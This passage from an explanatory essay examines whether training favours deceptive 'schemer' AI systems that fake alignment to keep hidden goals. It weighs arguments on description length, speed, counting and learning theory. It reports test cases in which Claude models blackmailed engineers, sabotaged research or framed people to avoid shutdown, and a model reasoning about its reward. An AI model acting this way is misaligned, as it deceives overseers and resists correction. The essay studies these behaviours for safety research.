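Shavit expects that storing a useful fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a system that searches for the fact has to consider and reject other candidates. He points to chess programs, where matching a few years' improvement in heuristics with computing power alone takes exponentially more computation. A system could make rediscovery easier by searching for a better way to search, but Shavit has seen no sign of this happening repeatedly in nature or in human development. He calls his intuition about how the two compare vague and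 suggests measuring the difference in existing models.

If he is right, developers could use the difference in speed by starting training with few passes through the network for each action and adding more only if the system performed badly. The honest design would need the fewest passes, so it would be the first to do the task well.

The argument covers only deceptive systems that training favours for being short or fast. A system might instead acquire a bad goal early in training and, once it understands its situation, keep that goal by pretending to share the intended one. Shavit also doesn't claim that the honest design is faithful to the base objective, since its proxy may fail in new situations.

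### What readers disputed

One reader objected that the programs share a planning routine that works with any goal, and that nobody knows how to train a network to have such a routine. Shavit replied that the argument becomes stronger if goals consist of many heuristics built into the planner, because heuristics take up much more space. A system that switched goals would also lack the heuristics for the new one at first. The same reader described an agent that learns to make a diamond look safe on camera instead of keeping it safe. Shavit agreed that his argument does not rule this out, but classed it as an ordinary bad proxy, since the agent has no other goal in reserve.

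Another reader expected a very capable system to identify the base objective almost instantly during normal planning, so F would be close to zero. Shavit answered that an honest system could take the same shortcut by storing only the goal of finding out what its environment calls for and doing it.

He gave the example of a customer-service chatbot. The honest system sees that customers want courtesy and is courteous. A system that wants paperclips first works out that it can't make many now, that it may be able to later, and that it should therefore do what its overseers want. It then still has to notice that customers want courtesy, so the earlier steps are extra reasoning that the honest system doesn't need.

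The reader pointed out that "I want X" is still shorter than "I want to find out what is wanted", but eventually agreed that a deceptive system would be either slower or longer than an honest one. This does not settle which design training would favour. Shavit's answer also makes the differences in length and speed smaller. The honest system no longer stores a long procedure, so the deceptive one saves few bits, and the deceptive system's extra reasoning may take only a few steps.

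### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith estimates both differences for deceptive systems of this kind, which he calls schemers. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that carries out fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. The system must decide to play along before it begins the task, and deciding takes at least ten steps, or about 0.1% of the computation. For the saving from a simpler goal, he uses his estimate that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a network's parameters, or 0.0001%. The first share is a thousand times the second, so he guesses that the extra reasoning uses more of the network's resources than the simpler goal saves.

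The ten steps cover only the initial decision. A deceptive system also has to keep checking whether playing along still serves its goal, and Carlsmith thinks this could take much more reasoning if developers test and monitor the system closely. Deception often takes extra effort for humans too. A murderer has to invent an account of the night of the murder and keep it consistent, while an innocent suspect can just remember what happened. But people often deceive others successfully, especially others less sophisticated than themselves.

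If the circuitry for this extra reasoning took up more than a millionth of the network, the deceptive system would save no space overall, and it would still need more computation at runtime.

### How many steps is a parameter worth?

Comparing the two percentages makes sense only if 1% of the parameters is worth about as much as 1% of the steps. The result would change only if 1% of the parameters were worth a thousand times as much as 1% of the steps. If the faithful system needs only a 50-parameter pointer in a network of a trillion parameters, that factor rises to at least 20 million.

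Carlsmith finds it hard to see how a simpler goal could make up for the extra reasoning it requires if its only benefit is to free parameters that the model can use to earn reward. He allows that training might favour simplicity for its own sake, but he knows of no reason to expect a preference strong enough to outweigh that reasoning.

A formal prior that combines length and speed can give the opposite answer. Filan and colleagues' speed prior treats a doubling of runtime like one extra bit of length. Under it, running for 10,000 steps instead of 9,990 adds about 0.0014 bits to the penalty, and saving one bit of length offsets that almost 700 times over. Nobody has shown that gradient descent follows this prior, or that it gives a percentage change in parameters the same weight as an equal percentage change in steps. The choice between these two weightings affects the answer more than any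 plausible correction to the ten-step difference.

Hubinger's talk also leaves open how large the gap is. If training favours the deceptive system by only ten bits, developers might make up the difference fairly easily, perhaps by combining several models, but if the difference is 10,000 bits, they might have to redesign the training process.

Larger models don't clearly favour either side, because both of Carlsmith's percentages shrink as models grow. With ten times as many steps, the decision takes up 0.01% of the computation, and with ten times as many parameters, the concept takes up 0.00001% of the network. The comparison changes only if steps and parameters grow at different rates.

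### Reasoning in parallel and remembering the result

Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and notes that it may not apply to networks that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work. For example, every system has to begin by interpreting its input, and if a deceptive system can decide to play along during that step, the decision may not delay the task. The decision still uses part of each layer, but this matters less if the layer has spare capacity.

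Memory can reduce the extra computation further. If a system decides once and reuses its conclusion on 1,000 inputs, the ten steps come to 0.0001% of the total computation, the same percentage that Carlsmith gives for the parameters. Shavit concedes that memory carried over between episodes may remove the pressure towards speed, so he recommends avoiding it. One reader thought developers could still penalise the time a system spends on each chess move or each predicted word.

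A remembered conclusion takes up space, which offsets some of the saving from a simpler goal. Remembering is also less useful for repeated checks, because their results may change.

Carlsmith suggests that once a network has stored the conclusion "do well in training" and this produces good behaviour, gradient descent might discard the original goal that led to it. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise expect that a system that only has to earn reward in training may gradually lose its other tendencies. Circuitry for situations that never arise in training lengthens the system's description without improving its score, so in this case a preference for simplicity counts against the deceptive design.

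A system that does a task only as a means to another goal might also do it less well. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for money to spend on paperclips. He expects the first to stack better, because more of that person's tastes and habits concern bricks, but he considers the argument speculative when applied to AI. A system with stored proxies is faster still, but Mallen and Shlegeris note that a deceptive system could use the same quick heuristics for routine work.

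### Would training notice the difference?

These arguments matter only if training is sensitive to very small differences. Carlsmith says training has "slack" when it leaves room for systems that fall a little short of the best. With enough slack, a difference of 0.1% of the computation or 0.0001% of the parameters wouldn't decide which system training produces. He thinks incidental choices, such as when developers stop training or how much space they give a model for working notes, could easily have larger effects.

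Suppose an extra 0.1% of computation raised a system's success rate from 50% to 50.1%. It would take about two million trials of each version before the difference was twice its standard error. A difference a thousand times smaller would take about two trillion trials of each. Gradient descent also has to estimate small improvements from noisy samples, although it does not compare finished systems.

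Mallen and Shlegeris also expect slack. They think many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain tricks that would have earned more reward.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, but that both could be too small to make a noticeable difference. If they are, he says, people's estimates will depend on what they believed before considering either one.

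### Models that reason before they answer

Carlsmith's calculation concerns a network that answers in a single pass. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before answering, and each additional word takes at least one more pass. The share of computation that a deceptive system uses for its extra reasoning therefore varies widely between tasks. A 50-word passage about why to pretend to cooperate would be 0.5% of a 10,000-word chain of reasoning but 25% of a 200-word one.

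Pressure towards speed also works differently when a model reasons in writing. A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post asked whether speed should count as a bias of training, since slowness seems to matter only if it lowers reward. The reply was that a penalty on the length of written reasoning does work through reward. Within a single forward pass, however, the network's depth strictly limits the number of sequential steps, whatever the reward.

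Pressure to keep written reasoning short discourages deceptive reasoning on easy inputs, but Hubinger suspected in 2022 that deception might still be the easiest way to do well on inputs that need long, complicated reasoning. He guessed that a model could therefore end up deceptive on some inputs but not others.

The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) revisits Carlsmith's calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers did not train its written reasoning to look harmless. The author guesses that needing extra reasoning doesn't matter for such a model, and proposes an experiment in which researchers take a model that opens its reasoning with a short deceptive passage and give it about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received. The author estimates a 75% chance that the passage would survive, even with a mild penalty on length. One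 reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and this model would rarely try leaving the passage out.

Even so, the author reports that the written reasoning of current models showed no such scheming in ordinary training environments, and attributes this mostly to other influences. Reinforcement learning adds little information compared with what a model has already learned from human text. A few megabytes of transcripts can teach a base model to reason the way a model trained with reinforcement learning does. The trained model's reasoning therefore stays fairly close to how a person would solve the problem, and people seldom work hard at a mathematics problem as part of a secret plan.

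Speed may still have an indirect effect. The same weights produce a model's short answers and its long reasoning, so habits formed when the model has little room for extra reasoning may carry over to when it has plenty. Partly for this reason, the author lowered their estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold from about 25% to about 15%.

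One reader replied with examples from an OpenAI model that, late in its reinforcement learning, wrote at length about what its reward might be. The author answered that the examples came from environments whose prompts pointed towards this behaviour. The examples suggest that reinforcement learning can leave in place far more reasoning about reward than Carlsmith's ten steps. They do not establish deceptive alignment, because a model can reason about reward without having an unrelated goal.

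Long reasoning could also change the goal itself. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) identifies the effect of reflection and deliberation on an AI's motivations as the most important factor missing from Mallen and Shlegeris's analysis. The comparisons of length and speed also omit this effect, because they assume that a system reasons about how to achieve its stored goal but never about whether to keep it.

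## Do neural networks face this trade-off at all?

Developers fix a neural network's number of parameters before training begins, and one pass through the network takes the same number of steps whatever values those parameters have. Gradient descent therefore does not choose among programs of different sizes, whereas the arguments about length and speed treat training as a choice among programs that favors shorter or faster ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject most of the theoretical case for expecting deceptive systems. In the discussion that followed, one of them argued that a network's fixed structure makes Solomonoff's prior, speed priors and penalties on circuit size irrelevant to neural networks.

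### Length and speed in a network of fixed size

Hubinger answered that the theory is easy to adapt to algorithms of fixed size. Suppose a computer takes strings of exactly 100 bits and ignores whatever comes after the program ends. A program that needs 20 bits leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ strings run it, while only 2⁵⁰ strings run a program that needs 50 bits. A random string is therefore about a billion times more likely to run the shorter program, although all the strings are equally long. Whether a network's parameters behave like these spare bits is an empirical question, and the experiments in which random networks tended to produce simple functions suggest that they do to some extent.

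Speed is different because a layer takes the same time to run whether or not it does useful work. Training therefore does not penalize computation within a single pass, and only the network's depth limits it. Belrose and Pope think this limit makes deception less likely. They describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. The same limit would hamper an honest system that had to infer what serves a complicated base objective before it could plan, so it also favors stored proxies.

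A model that writes out its reasoning has no fixed runtime, since each extra token (a word or part of a word) takes another pass through the network. Developers then decide what the extra passes cost, and they have made different choices. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the required format and charged nothing for length. Over the course of training, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Moonshot AI did charge for length when it trained Kimi k1.5 in 2025. It sampled several responses to the same problem and gave each a length score of

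0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Moonshot added this score to the reward for a correct response, so the shortest response could gain half a point and the longest could lose half a point. A wrong response could lose points for its length but never gain any. Moonshot introduced the score gradually because it could slow early training.

Under this rule, the penalty per token depends on how much the responses vary in length. An extra 50 tokens lowers the score by about 0.01 points if the responses range from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and by 0.25 points if they range from 200 to 400.

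Developers can also accidentally give a model an incentive to use more or less computation. Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for R1-Zero, divided the training signal for each response by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore received a tenth as much correction per token as one of 1,000 tokens. This favoured shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

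A penalty on the length of written reasoning does not apply to computation inside the network. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability could respond to the penalty by moving some of its reasoning into its layers, where depth is limited but using it requires no extra computation.

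Because neural networks have a fixed size, we can't apply the formal priors to them directly or use those priors to calculate exactly how many steps trade off against one bit. Computations within a network still compete for parameters and depth, and in reasoning models, developers partly decide how heavily to penalize runtime.

### A goal with no place of its own

The lengths of two goals are easiest to compare if a network keeps its goal separate from the machinery that pursues it, as a chess program does with its scoring rule and its search. Carlsmith calls these parts a "goal slot" and a "goal-achieving engine". If they are separate, putting a new goal in the slot redirects the whole engine.

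Belrose and Pope do not expect training to produce this arrangement, because it is inefficient. Drawing on the researcher Beren Millidge, they argue that an engine able to pursue any goal has to retain information that its current goal never requires. It also cannot use shortcuts that work only for that goal. They expect a network to learn many heuristics instead, each triggered by certain situations. On this view, which they call goal reductionism, a goal is a description people give of a pattern of behaviour.

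This objection itself assumes a trade-off, in that general machinery takes more computation than specialised habits. It resembles the pre-computation argument for stored proxies. If Belrose and Pope are right, training is even more likely to favour a patchwork of heuristics over a system that derives its actions from one objective. The objection is a bigger problem for the comparison between a deceptive system's short goal and an honest system's long one, because that comparison assumes that both systems use the same machinery.

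Belrose and Pope also argue that we may learn little about what a system does from its explicit inner objective. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N operation plans, a classifier scores each by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Increasing N makes the search more powerful, but they don't expect it to produce a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical records and would not give such a plan an extremely low score. They expect plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as one that has staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

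The example is a reasonable argument against expecting elaborate schemes from a simple inner objective, but it is less reassuring about fidelity. A planner that cleans the room and leaves the patient untreated has failed its base objective, and more search made the failure worse.

Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, the frog eats equally well with either aim, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead conclude that there is no precise inner aim for selection to produce. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

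The frog is in the same position as the two systems that press a button to turn on a lamp. If someone fills its pond with floating black pellets, it will either snap at them or not, whatever we say about its aims. Belrose and Pope accept that nobody knows which learned patterns will dominate in situations unlike the training data. We can therefore ask about fidelity without mentioning goals. Among the ways of extending the trained behaviour to new situations, does training favour one that needs less computation over the intended one?

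Carlsmith thinks goals explain more than reductionism allows. Someone who buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York represents that aim and how the ticket serves it. If AI systems plan as people do, he thinks they have goals in a substantial sense. He agrees that if they have goals only in a weaker sense, scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis.

### Counting goals

Belrose and Pope's essay mainly criticizes the counting argument. According to this argument, a schemer, or deceptive system, can have almost any long-term goal, while a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so training would probably produce a schemer.

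Belrose and Pope respond with a parody of the counting argument. A network that has learned to add two four-digit numbers must give the right answer to 100 million problems, each with 19,999 conceivable answers. In an experiment they cite, the network trained on only 992 problems. The number of functions that get those 992 right, whatever they do on the others, has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions are useless on new problems. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should have memorised its training problems and failed on the rest, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

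Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, even though ordinary training tends to avoid them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks with an extra reward for failing on held-out data. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

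Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing is known to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a chord drawn at random across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. The question has no correct answer unless one knows how the chord was drawn. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

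Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions, each with equal weight, when it should count the algorithms or parameter settings that produce them. Far more of the 100-bit strings in the example encode a short program that adds correctly than encode one that stores 992 answers and then behaves arbitrarily. Counting this way predicts that networks will generalise, so their success at generalising is no evidence against it. It could still favour schemers if schemers have shorter descriptions.

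One reader of the essay illustrated the link between counting and simplicity with two specifications. The first says "the goal is helpfulness", while the second says only "the goal is" and takes the goal from whatever random bits follow. Leaving the goal open makes the second specification shorter and also lets it cover an enormous number of goals.

Weighing schemers against other systems in this way requires knowing how much of a real network's parameter space each kind occupies. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over that space but that nobody understands it well enough to do so effectively. His opponent thought that a calculation using the actual distribution of starting parameters would no longer be a counting argument, because it would not assume that anything was equally likely. By then they disagreed less about the mathematics than about what to believe without such a calculation.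 Hubinger said he had come to expect more from experiments than from theory.

Carlsmith had never relied on the strict version of the argument. His own "hazy" version is that many kinds of goal could lead to scheming, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. He defends it with an example in which Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Suppose Bob also went out the week before, in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and chose golf. The same reasoning would have wrongly predicted a cinema, but that hardly shows that he avoids Chinese food.

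Carlsmith says the discovery that networks don't overfit shows that training is biased towards some functions over others, and the next step is to ask which ones. If networks avoid overfitting because training is biased towards simple functions, one still has to ask whether schemers are simple. He would give counting arguments little attention if there were direct evidence that training selects against schemers, and he thinks such evidence is a better subject for debate than the principle of indifference.

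Another reader pointed to CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to make agents pursue it. Countless strange rules would also have fit those levels, but the agents learned none of them. The reply was that a CoinRun agent does not know it is in training. A system that knows this can do well in every training level with any long-term goal, so no choice of levels would reveal which goal it has. CoinRun therefore supports the view that a modest amount of varied data removes a crude proxy, but it has little bearing on systems that could deceive.

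The dispute also affects the compression argument. The estimate that a 40-bit base objective has about a thousand shorter alternatives that fit the data is a count based on an assumed share of strings that fit. It shows that shorter alternatives probably exist. Showing that training would select one also requires weighting them by how likely training is to select each, and nobody has measured those weights for real networks.

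### Do networks learn to search?

The computation required for planning matters only if a system plans. Hubinger's proof that minimal circuits can be deceptive assumes tasks that the smallest circuit solves by search. Critics answer that search is not the most efficient method for the tasks and architectures of modern machine learning, so there is no pressure for gradient descent to select it. The two positions are partly compatible, because Hubinger asked whether a speed penalty could rule out deception in every case, while the critics asked what training usually produces and used a narrower definition of search.

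Some networks learn to plan without being told to. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied one that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by trial and error from reward alone, and its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. But its structure was suited to planning, since it had a memory and a set of layers that ran several times before each move.

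Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square of the puzzle, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and which way. The probes could read out routes the agent had not yet taken. The researchers followed these predictions from one pass to the next and saw routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They also saw the agent replace routes that turned out not to work.

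A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations to encode a different route. The agent usually followed that route, even in puzzles where a shorter one was available. They also made the agent stand still for a few moves at the start of a puzzle. Its internal plans became more accurate during the delay, and the extra time helped it solve puzzles it would otherwise have failed. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared.

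This is good evidence against the claim that gradient descent never favours internal search. It also fits Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which search is useful when there are too many situations to prepare for. But the evidence comes from a small network in a single game, with an architecture that makes repeated computation easy. The probes revealed the agent's plans but not the standard it used to judge them. Bush and colleagues did not train the agent with a proxy that could later diverge from the reward, so their experiment leaves open whether limited computation would have led it to adopt one.

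### Simple without being short

Even if training prefers simple solutions, "simple" may not mean "short to describe". Carlsmith complains that discussions of the subject are often vague about what simplicity is and how gradient descent selects for it. Belrose and Pope add that if one picks a language that gives short descriptions to whatever training is likely to produce, then "simple" just means "likely", and intuitions about which goals sound simple don't help predict which goals training will produce.

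They prefer to start from biases that researchers have observed in networks, such as a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer seems to fit this bias poorly, because it would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. In response to this kind of argument, Carlsmith says that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the change, so whether it counts as smooth depends on whether one looks at its goal or its behaviour.

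Singular learning theory measures complexity by the learning coefficient λ, and by this measure a shorter program is not always simpler. One example uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program from a tape and runs it. Suppose that each time the machine reads one particular symbol of the program, it sees a 1 instead of a 0 with a small probability ε. The program is robust to s errors in that position if its output is still right whenever the machine misreads the symbol at most s times in a run.

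The proof looks at how fast the error in the output grows as ε rises from zero. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the measure of error may grow as fast as ε². If the program is robust to s errors, all the terms up to ε^(s+1) vanish, because each of them comes only from runs with too few misreadings to matter. The error then grows no faster than ε^(s+2), which leaves a wider range of ε in which the program works almost perfectly. Since λ measures how much room there is around a solution, a wider range means a lower λ. That symbol adds at most

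1 / (s + 2)

to the total. A symbol with no protection can add up to 1/2, one that tolerates a single error up to 1/3, and one that tolerates two errors up to 1/4.

A program can gain this protection by running its calculation three times and taking a majority vote. Suppose a program has 60 bits, each of which adds the full 1/2 to λ, so λ is 30. In a second version that takes a majority vote, the 60 original bits add only 1/3 each, but 12 unprotected bits of voting code add 1/2 each, so λ is 26. If the contributions simply add up, a Bayesian learner would favour the second version by a factor of n⁴ after n examples, which is a trillion after 1,000 examples. The second version is 20% longer and takes about three times as long to run.

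A preference for simplicity in this sense can therefore work against both short descriptions and fast computation. This preference might also affect the estimate that a network can specify a goal with a 50-bit pointer. If changing any one bit makes the pointer pick out a different concept, the pointer has no redundancy. A goal that the network identifies through several overlapping cues could take more bits and still have a lower λ.

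Nobody knows whether gradient descent shares this preference. One possible sign that it does is that language models contain "backup heads", which take over when researchers disable other components with the same function. The preference may also be linked to behaviour, though this is speculative. An agent that keeps firm control of its surroundings can correct its mistakes as it goes, so it may need a less exact policy.

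### What language models learn from reasons

Experiments can show how trained values carry over to new situations, even if theory can't settle which solutions training prefers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting a fault in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In 22% of tests, which used fictional scenarios, the model blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down.

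The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the tests, in which the assistant did not misbehave. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still acted correctly but also explained its reasons. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

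A dataset of only 3 million tokens did as well as the larger one, though it contained no such scenarios. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader set of automated audits, whereas training on scenarios like the tests had not improved results on audits of other behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

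They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

One explanation is that examples of good behaviour fit too many rules. An assistant that declines to blackmail an engineer might be following a principle about coercion or a habit of refusing in stories of that type. For this reason, Anthropic proposes a related method, model spec midtraining. It teaches a model the content of its specification and the reasoning behind it before showing it examples, so that the model is more likely to connect the examples to the intended principle. In terms of two-part messages, the earlier documents might shorten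 the part that states the principle. Kutasov and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text when its safety training does not cover a situation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to a particular character.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI. This made it less aligned in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, models scored similarly whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape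 Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general preference for broad rules over narrow ones. That preference seemed to explain why a model trained to give bad medical advice can become harmful on other subjects, but if models had it, good character should spread just as easily.

Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey measured how many parameters or how much computation a model needs to represent an objective. The 3 million and 85 million tokens are amounts of training data, and the two datasets differed in content and quality as well as size. One dataset taught the desired behaviour more efficiently, but a principle could be easier to teach because it is shorter to represent, because the model had already partly learned it, or because the examples were better written.
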